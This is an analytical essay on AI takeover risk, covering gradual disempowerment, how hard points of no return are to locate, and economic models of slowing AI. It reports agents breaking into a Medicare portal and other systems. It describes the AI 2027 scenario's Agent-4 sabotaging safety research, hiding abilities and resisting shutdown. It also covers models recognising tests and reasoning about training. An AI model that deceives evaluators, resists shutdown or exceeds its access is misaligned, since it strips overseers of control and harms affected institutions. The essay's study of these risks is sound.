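Tom Davidson instead expects a few people to end up with most of the power and keep it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people would lose their wages but not their capital, and that AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything they earn above that. In the calculation above, human wealth would then grow at least as fast as AI wealth, so the human share would not shrink. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, so most of the others would not benefit unless the owners or the state shared the income.

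Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may supply most of it, but people with money will decide what sells. Those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who flourish. As for the state, he finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were aligned. Truthful advisers would warn them, and the group is small enough to coordinate. He guesses that futures in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

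Defenders of the original argument reply that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. People who lose their savings today can still earn a living, but they couldn't if their labour had no value. Consumer demand is no safeguard either, because culture shapes what consumers want. Leaders might even see the danger and accept it in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI systems take over.

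People can also keep formal power after losing real control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that English kings lost their power in open conflict, with Parliament's supporters beheading Charles I and later overthrowing James II. They take the example as evidence that a loss of power on that scale would look much more like an open takeover than a gradual drift.

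Davidson also tried to construct the most plausible version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about twenty AI companies compete, and their systems are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People gain an advantage over each other by letting these systems pursue some worthless aims of their own, and they adopt ideologies that justify doing so. A minority sees what is happening, but its share of wealth and influence shrinks because it is reluctant to use AI in this way.

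Davidson's criticism weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but it does much less to reassure people outside the small group that would keep it. Those billions of people could no longer change course unless that group chose to listen to them. Davidson agrees that this is a serious risk, and says that Kulveit and colleagues have found a new way it could happen, without a coup.

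### Would people let it happen?

Davidson thinks that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as its problems emerge, because it would give them more warning than a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the gradual disempowerment scenario for treating society as passive. The scenario includes feedback that makes disempowerment worse, but none that slows it down. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

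Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong worker protections, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. People might lose influence quickly in one country and slowly or never in another. If so, the countries where they kept it could serve as a warning and an example to the rest.

The historical cases support only part of this argument. People do resist, but the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges, and the power looms stayed. Differences between countries might not last either, if those that adopted AI more slowly fell behind economically or militarily and had to catch up. Jedlička makes a good case that the future could go in many directions, but gives no reason to think that most of them lead back to human control.

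### How permanent would it be?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. Most of the paper's argument about the economy, culture and the state concerns the first. Its argument for the second is that the losses reinforce each other, but a self-reinforcing process can still stop when something outside it changes.

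So far, something outside has always changed. Empires, religions and economic systems that seemed permanent have all declined or changed beyond recognition. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. Societies have changed because rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, someone invented something or a neighbour invaded, and technology could end each of these causes. This is a fair reply, but most of the causes would have to end, since a ruler who never dies can still lose a war.

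MacAskill adds that anyone who doubts lasting effects should doubt them consistently. If AI disempowered humanity, it would probably build a civilisation of its own, so the long-term case against a takeover depends on that civilisation being worse than a human one. Someone who accepts this case already believes that one event can determine how good the far future is, and has no obvious reason to deny that one country's victory over another could do the same.

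In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it decays as programmers keep changing it. Immortality does not end competition either, since many immortal beings could compete with one another. For values to last, a single power with stable values would have to take over the world, and Hanson doubts that one AI system could get so far ahead of all the others.

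MacAskill's later idea of reloading the original AGI partly answers the first objection, because it would reveal whether newer versions had drifted from the original's goals. But the original might contain mistakes, and it would have to rule on situations its makers had never imagined. Judges have reached very different rulings under the same Constitution, and a machine that read it the same way every time might produce results that none of the drafters would have wanted.

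Hanson also expects any power that ruled the Earth to face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If he is right, no regime on Earth would last forever. But a billion years of dictatorship would still be a point of no return for today's voters and legislators, because the loss only has to last as long as the period they care about.

In his book, MacAskill recommends institutions that would preserve a variety of values and give humanity time, perhaps centuries, to work out what a good future would be. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might well fix its own values instead. Commitments that expire after a set time can reduce this danger, provided that whoever holds the power lets them expire.

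### Options that nobody uses

An open option has little value if the people who hold it would not use it well. This objection arose in a debate about human extinction. Some people argue that even those who are unsure whether the future will be good should try to prevent extinction, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors can learn more and decide later whether civilisation should continue.

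*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that in the worst futures, nobody would make that decision. If the inhabitants could reflect carefully and act together for everyone's good, their world would probably not be so terrible. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm in the long-term future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. These agents would make worse decisions than people today, so leaving the choice to them has little value.

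Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and that a society that stops a bad future brings its value up to zero. If every society would do so when necessary, the expected value would be ½ × 100 = 50. Now suppose that 90% of societies in good futures would be able and willing to stop a bad one, but only 10% of societies in bad futures would. Only the societies in bad futures need the option, so the expected value is ½ × 100 − ½ × 90 = 5. Using the average of 50% would overestimate it as ½ × 100 − ½ × 50 = 25.

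The essay recommends putting some effort now into preventing the worst outcomes, instead of relying on later generations to stop them. It does not recommend taking more risks with extinction. Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, agrees that the argument from option value is weaker than many people think, but still gives it some weight. Later generations will know more, and even a careful and well-meaning society would have some risks left to reduce.

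One reader points out in a comment on the essay that the argument works best for people who will hold the option themselves. Humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that reader would want, and even individuals can become selfish or corrupt. A board that postpones a decision for a year can expect most of its members to still want roughly the same things, but people who leave a decision to whoever governs in a hundred years can't expect this of their successors, especially if AI systems, or the few people who control them, govern by then.

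## Why are points of no return hard to locate in advance?

People who want to use an option before it disappears need to know roughly how long they have. Asteroid mission planners could calculate this because they knew the orbits, the rockets and the strength of the rock. Nobody can do the same calculation in AI development, for several largely unrelated reasons.

### The boundary depends on responses nobody has tried

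*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might lose control of its AI systems. By September 2027, its newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and also handles the company's cybersecurity. An older model then notices that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise disturbs their workings, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the research. Other tools suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one ending OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and in the other it keeps using Agent-4 and AI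 systems take over.

Readers who accept this story still disagree about when the takeover became unavoidable. Online discussions of it, a sequel and the scenario itself suggest at least five dates:

| Moment in the story | Why it might already be too late |
|---|---|
| Rival companies ask for regulation in July | The president already supports OpenBrain and will not slow it down |
| OpenBrain spends too little on checking Agent-4 | If nobody ever catches Agent-4, there is no later decision to get right |
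| Agent-4 becomes able to resist a shutdown | An order to shut it down would fail |
| The people overseeing Agent-4 clear it of suspicion | They will not get another chance to stop it |
| Its successor, Agent-5, starts to influence the people in charge of it | They can no longer decide against it |

The July date differs from the others partly because it is too late for the rival companies but not for the president. The remaining disagreement is about what would happen if people tried to intervene. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) departs from *AI 2027* at the shutdown and explores what would follow if Agent-4 resisted. One reader finds resistance likely because Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and prepared for a shutdown, for example by escaping from its data centres. A defender of the original story replied that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but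 poor at office politics, and that the committee might decide out of its sight and act before it could react. If so, the point of no return could depend on whether the committee met in private.

Trying to shut Agent-4 down would show whether OpenBrain still could, but it would also use up the option that people wanted to measure. OpenBrain could rehearse on a weaker model instead. A successful rehearsal would show that the shutdown switch works and that the staff know how to use it, but a more capable model might still stop them from using it.

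The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that they are too dangerous to use, although an expert could have steered the car back in time. A program that learns the boundary between safe and unsafe states from a mediocre driver's attempts makes the same mistake and places it too early. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a separate recovery policy solely for safety, and judge each state by how well that policy would do from there. The best recovery policy is at least as safe as any other policy in every state, so its boundary never rules out a state that another policy could have kept safe.

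In AI development, the recovery policies would be shutdown plans, emergency laws and agreements between rival countries. Nobody has used most of them against a capable AI system that resists. People may place the point of no return too late if they assume these plans will work, or too early if they consider only today's plans, since someone may think of better ones.

### There is no record of past crossings

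Researchers can sometimes locate a point of no return from records, if many similar cases have passed it. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) searched intensive care records for dead-ends, which it defines as states from which a patient will die whatever treatments follow. The records came from 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. They covered up to 72 hours per patient in four-hour steps. Each step included 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

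Their method uses three neural networks. The first turns a patient's history up to that moment into a state. The second learns values *Q*_D from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. In theory, −*Q*_D(*s*, *a*) is the lowest probability of death that doctors could still achieve after giving treatment *a* in state *s*. A state is a dead-end if this probability is 1 for every treatment. The third network learns *Q*_R from a reward of +1 for recovery, as a check on the second.

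The values also limit how often a doctor should use a risky treatment. Fatemi and colleagues prove that it is enough to cap the probability of choosing each treatment at 1 + *Q*_D(*s*, *a*), the best remaining chance of recovery. For example, if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, the rule allows it at most 20% of the time. The method can therefore warn against bad treatments even when the records contain too little data to show which is best.

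The researchers first tested the method in a small artificial world where they knew which squares were dead-ends. With cut-offs of −0.7 for *Q*_D and 0.7 for *Q*_R, it identified nearly all of them. For the hospital data, they had to use much looser cut-offs. They applied these to the median values over the 25 treatments and chose −0.25 and 0.75 for a red flag because that pair gave the fewest errors. A red flag therefore corresponds to an estimated risk of death of about 25%, whereas the actual risk at a true dead-end is 100%. The networks tend to underestimate the risk, but nobody knows by how much in a particular case.

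Fatemi and colleagues tested the flags on 2,942 patients whose records they had not used for training. They estimate that 2.7% of those who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with false alarms for 0.2% of survivors. More than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients a day before death counted as harmful. Among patients who died, 32.6% (about 92 people) had a red flag for more than eight hours in a row, compared with 0.5% of survivors (about 13 people).

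The 13 survivors were not in a dead-end, since they recovered. Nobody can say how many of the other 92 were, because nobody can go back and treat them differently. The records also count patients as deaths if staff disconnected their life support or they asked for treatment to stop, so a network may learn to treat death as unavoidable in states where doctors usually give up. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating even a red flag as an exact dead-end, and they did not test the method at another hospital.

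The large difference between the two groups shows that the flags still contain useful information. But making them this informative took nearly 20,000 histories of patients with broadly similar bodies, and AI development has only one history. Even if each of the past ten years counted as an independent trial with the same risk, ten years without a disaster would be compatible with a risk of up to 26% a year, at which the chance of ten safe years is about 5% (0.74¹⁰). The years were also not alike, since the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2016.

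Tabletop exercises can play out many possible histories, and Kokotajlo had taken part in many exercises before the scenario appeared. But a person has to decide whether a shutdown works or a government reacts in time, so the results show what the organisers believe about AI. Running many exercises can help find gaps in a plan, but it can't replace evidence from real outcomes.

### Effects and reports arrive late

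On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. The following timeline comes from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

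| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
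| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of training and test runs. It then sent its warning to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for about 36 hours. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

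Other incidents that year came to light late. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice its agent's break-in at Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

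The three-month delay made little difference in the Medicare breach because the breach did little harm. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. But such delays make a point of no return harder to locate, because a government that counts the incidents it knows about sees the situation as it was several months earlier. If an agent had instead left a copy of itself on the server, the copy would have had three months to spread.

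Even when reports are prompt, the effects of a decision can also be slow to appear. An office that stops training clerks notices nothing until it needs them. Methods that learn from experience have trouble with such delays. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that failure comes at most *H* steps after a system enters a dead-end. Without chance events, their measure of danger is then 0 in a safe state and at least *γ*^(*H*−1) in a dead-end, where *γ* is a discount factor below 1. With *γ* = 0.9 and a delay of at most 10 steps, a dead-end scores at least 0.39, which is easily distinguished from 0. With a delay of up to 100 steps, it may score only 0.00003, and an ordinary estimation error would hide the difference. A discount factor closer to 1 would make the difference clear again, but choosing it requires knowing roughly how long the delay can be. The records also have to be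 long enough to include the failure.

### Fast growth leaves little time

Even people who could measure the capability of AI systems perfectly would need to know at what level corrections stop working. If capability doubles every *T* months, an uncertainty of a factor *k* about this threshold becomes an uncertainty of *T* × log₂ *k* months about the date it is reached. For example, if they know the threshold only to within a factor of ten, the date is uncertain by about 3.3*T* months. A response that takes *L* months has to start by the time capability reaches a fraction 2^(−*L*/*T*) of the threshold if it is to finish before corrections stop working.

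| Capability doubles every | Uncertainty about the date | Level at which a 12-month response must start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 months | 1/2 of the threshold |
| 6 months | 20 months | 1/4 |
| 4 months | 13 months | 1/8 |
| 2 months | 7 months | 1/64 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Faster growth makes the date more certain, because capability crosses the whole range of possible thresholds in less time, but it also means the response has to start while the systems still look harmless.

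Suppose capability doubles every four months, a response takes 12 months, and the threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 100 on some scale. The response has to start by the time capability reaches an eighth of the threshold, which is 12.5 if the threshold is 100 but 1.25 if it is 10. Anyone who waits until capability reaches 12.5 therefore risks starting more than a month after the threshold has been crossed. If people also learn about capability three months late, as with the Medicare breach, they would have to start at about a thirteenth of the threshold.

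*AI 2027* describes a faster course of events, in which AI systems speed up AI research. The systems match the best human programmers in March 2027, surpass the best AI researchers by August or September, and are much better than people at every intellectual task by December. To finish by December, a 12-month response would have to begin before the first milestone. In July 2025, three months after publication, an update to the forecasts behind the scenario moved the median date for that milestone back by a year and a half, which is longer than the whole response would take.

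One largely sympathetic critic argues that the most likely year for a point of no return can be well before the median. A war over Taiwan or a trade dispute could delay AI by years, while few surprises could bring it forward by as much. Planning for the most likely year therefore probably means being too early, though planning for the median leaves an even chance of being too late.

The calculation also has weaknesses because capability is not a single quantity and shortages of chips, electricity or data might slow growth. Slower growth would give people more time to respond, but it would also make the date harder to predict, as the table shows.

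### Statistical warning signs are weak

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is close to a tipping point, where a small change leads to a large and often lasting shift. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back to the bottom quickly after a push. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and when the bowl is flat, it doesn't return at all.

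In a simple model, *x* is the distance from equilibrium, and at each step

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + noise

where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. As *a* approaches 1, consecutive measurements become more alike, because their correlation is *a*. They also vary more widely, because the variance of *x* is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − *a*².

| Share left after one step (*a*) | Steps until half the disturbance is gone | Variance, relative to the noise |
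|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Researchers can look for these two trends in a series of measurements without knowing the system's equations, and this sometimes works. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to one lake and compared it with another that they left alone. In work published in 2011, they found warning signs in the first lake more than a year before its food web finished shifting.

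But some shifts come without this sign, because a strong enough push can knock the ball out of even a deep bowl. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no slowing down in Greenland ice cores before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that such pushes probably caused them. Slowing down can also occur in systems that are not about to shift, and both measures can rise just because the disturbances have changed.

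The method also needs a lot of data. With 40 measurements, an estimate of *a* has a typical error of about 0.14 when the true value is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.7. A real increase from 0.5 to 0.7 between two sets of 40 measurements would be hard to distinguish from chance. Even with long records, the date of tipping may remain very uncertain. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues extrapolated from records of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation and got tipping dates between 2050 and 8065 under different reasonable assumptions.

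The method suits AI development even less. It assumes a system that stays near an equilibrium while conditions around it change slowly, but companies are changing AI as fast as they can. People could measure how long it takes to repair the damage after each incident, and a rising trend would be worrying. But there have been few incidents so far, they vary greatly, and some remained unknown for months.

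A point of no return also need not be a tipping point. A car heading for a wall moves no differently as it passes the last place where braking could stop it in time. In the earlier example of the gap between capability and oversight, the gap grew from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3 in exactly the same way, but only the second step took the system out of its viability kernel. That step changed what a correction would have achieved, which measurements of a system that nobody is correcting don't show.

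### Systems may behave differently under test

Measurements of an AI system may mislead because the system can react to being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model's release.

The more often models recognise a test, the less reliable it is. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious flaw and that sound models pass a test 95% of the time. Suppose also that flawed models pass 95% of the time if they recognise the test, but 20% of the time if they mistake it for real use.

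| Share of tests that flawed models recognise | Chance that a model which passed is flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Half | 6.3% |
| All | 10% |

In the last row, passing the test provides no information, and more tests of the same kind would not help. In *AI 2027*, the tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them. While training Agent-4's predecessor, the researchers see less and less dishonesty but cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

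Behaviour during training can mislead people in a similar way. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, without prompting, how its behaviour in training might influence later models. The goals it tried to preserve seemed to be the ones it thought its developers wanted. But a model with harmful goals could reason in the same way, and its developers might then wrongly believe that training had removed those goals. The finding shows that developers can't assume a model treats training as just another task, but it is about occasional reasoning and doesn't show that any model has escaped correction.

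When a model hides an ability or an aim, people think they are further from a point of no return than they are. Collecting more records of the same kind can at least reduce the other measurement problems, such as late reports and scarce data.

### The case for usable warning

Some people expect AI to give ample warning. Abilities usually appear in a weak form before they become dangerous, and a system that fails badly in one place has probably had minor failures in many others. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, predicts that AI hacking will frighten people before AI bioterrorism does. The incidents of 2026 fit this prediction. That order is fortunate, because a government can recover from the theft of some statistics but might not recover from an engineered pandemic.

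The Medicare breach also led the Australian government to act. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct implications minor, but his government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also describes the regulator as a response to the breach.

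Deceptive systems may also give warnings, because they are unlikely to become perfect at deception all at once. If a flawed model hid its flaw in 95% of tests, and the tests were independent, it would have about a 92% chance of revealing the flaw at least once in 50 tests. However, tests that resemble each other are not independent, and sound models also fail some tests by accident. In the story, the people who catch Agent-4 have several suspicious findings, each with a possible innocent explanation, and have to decide whether these are enough.

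Small failures are the best way to learn how slowly people respond. Before June 2026, nobody could have known that OpenAI would take 54 days to record such a breach and another 29 to report it, or that the news would take nine more to reach the prime minister's office. Each of these delays can be shortened, and any reduction moves the point of no return later, which is useful even to people who don't know where that point is.

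Small failures reveal little about where the threshold is. A harmless incident may mean that defences are strong or that the next incident will be worse, and people tend to choose the explanation they already believed. Incidents also give little warning of dangers that don't occur on a small scale. For example, a break-in at a statistics portal reveals something about the security of government websites, but not whether a country that depends on AI could still turn it off.

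Whether a warning is usable therefore depends on how long it takes to act on it. Australia's planned legislation is due in 2027. If capability doubled every four months, as in the illustration, AI systems would be about three times as capable on 1 January 2027 as when the agent entered the portal.

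## Does option value favour slowing AI development?

Option value seems to favour waiting, because people who don't know where a point of no return lies have reason to approach it slowly. Releasing a very capable AI system may be irreversible, but a decision to wait can be reversed later, and researchers understand such systems better every year.

The option value argument is too broad in this general form, because it would apply to almost any large change. One critic in an online debate objected that all large changes are hard to reverse, and that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution. A defender replied that caution might have been right at the time, since we know only in hindsight that industrialisation went well, but conceded that people probably could not have used the extra time to learn anything useful.

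That concession weakens the comparison with AI, because waiting is worthwhile only if people learn enough to make up for what they lose by waiting. There was little reason to delay industrialisation, since delay would have kept people poor for longer and later governments could still pass laws to make factories safer. The case for delaying AI is stronger if a failure could be permanent and if research makes failure less likely. Several recent economic models examine these conditions.

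### Harms that become known with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Let *μ* be the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* the probability that a sector gets stuck. A sector should switch once

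yearly gain from switching > *μ* · *λ* · *η* · lasting loss from being stuck

Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 10% a year and *η* is 50%. Switching gains 1 unit a year, and being stuck would lose 300 units. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 units a year, so the sector should wait. After about twelve and a half years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to 6.7%, the expected loss equals the gain, and the sector should switch. In the full model, gains and losses also grow over time. Sectors with less to lose should switch earlier, so society as a whole adopts the technology gradually.

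If the new technology improves faster, it should be adopted more slowly, at least after an initial period. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes being stuck with it worse. At a discount rate of 5%, a yearly loss that grows by 3% a year adds up to 50 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 4% adds up to 100 times. If the cost of being stuck in the example doubled to 600, the sector should wait almost 20 years.

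Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. They measure these in lost output and leave modelling extinction to other economists. They also assume that society learns about the harms at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread.

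### Harms that only use reveals

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, rejects that assumption. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, he argues that the harm from misinformation and the effects of AI on schools and jobs are hard to assess without releasing AI into the real world. Faster adoption would then reveal the harms sooner and bring the benefits earlier. The case for faster adoption is stronger still if people can reverse it.

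The example changes if *μ* falls at a rate proportional to the share of sectors that use the technology. If no sector switches, *μ* stays at 20% forever and waiting achieves nothing. If a tenth of them switch, gaining the same reassurance takes about 125 years instead of 12.5, but if a disaster happens during that time, at most a tenth of the economy is stuck with the technology. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* accordingly recommends small experiments that can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of a pause.

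This is good advice for harms that appear on a small scale. It is less helpful for an AI system that behaves well until it can resist correction, because a small trial would go well and encourage a larger one.

People probably learn in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The company captures more of the gains than society does, or suffers less of the harm, and it may know more than the regulator. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a cap on scale that changes as new information arrives. A company that stays below the cap does so because it values being able to stop later, and society benefits from that caution too. The theorem doesn't establish how low the cap should be. If the regulator has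 little reason to worry, the cap might be higher than any company would want to go. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out what rivals might do.

### What a year of delay buys

Slowing AI development reduces the total risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends only on how far the developers advance. If they take two years over an advance instead of one, the danger from the move is the same, but the danger from the existing model accumulates for twice as long. At 1% a month, that danger would rise from about 11% to 21%.

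How much safer AI development can become depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI companies take 18 months to get from a system that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% risk of permanently losing control. A regulator wants to limit the risk to about 1% a month, but can delay each milestone by at most a year before a rival country catches up.

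Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to this, each halving would take about 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has at most 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet the limits on both risk and time.

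Gan finds that doing safety research before capability research is a good plan. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the original course of development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, but they show that a year's delay can be very valuable if safety research is productive and inadequate otherwise.

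Gilson (2026) reports that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, ran 10 million simulations of how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. The best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have reduced it.

### The people who die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might find cures for ageing and most diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, considering only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it works and keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is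 between launching it now and never, and the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence gave them only 60 more years on average, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people could also launch it later, when it is safer. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

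*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It leads to the following delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

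People gain too little by waiting if research makes little progress, whereas rapid progress means they don't have to wait long. The formula also implies that whenever a delay is worthwhile, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch while it is still about 19%, because the deaths during another year of waiting would then outweigh the gain in safety.

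However, safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to be most productive in the weeks and months after AGI first exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers can also test the system, launch early if it passes and keep working if it fails. This adds to the value of waiting, though less so if the system can recognise the tests.

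The length of the delay depends heavily on whose interests count, and also on how many people die while they wait. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, suspects that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high, because about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Because deaths are concentrated among the old, the lower figure is more accurate for a delay of a few years, but the rate for people now alive will rise as they age. At 0.75%, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year would justify a delay of 20 years instead of 9.

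For someone who also cares about future generations, the main drawback of waiting is the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this risk at roughly 0.1% a year. With *m*₀ at 0.1% and *m*₁ at zero, the same formula gives a delay of about 38 years, with a launch only once the risk from AI has fallen below 1%. Bostrom noted in 2003 that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk, and he leaves that perspective for future work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a planner acting for humankind may prefer never to develop AI that can replace all human labour if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. The planner would accept the risk only if there were no limit to how much better off greater wealth could make people.

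Caring about future generations doesn't justify waiting for certainty. If the risk from AI were 0.5% and falling by a tenth each year, waiting another year would reduce it by 0.05 percentage points but add 0.1 points of risk from other sources. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates of a pause who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. He favours a delay of at least a few years under ideal conditions, since safety research only has to lower AI risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to justify it.

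### Why rivals might not wait

Waiting keeps an option open only if nobody else closes it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the probability that it is safe, and *D* the cost to each player if it is not. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

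Leader: *L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

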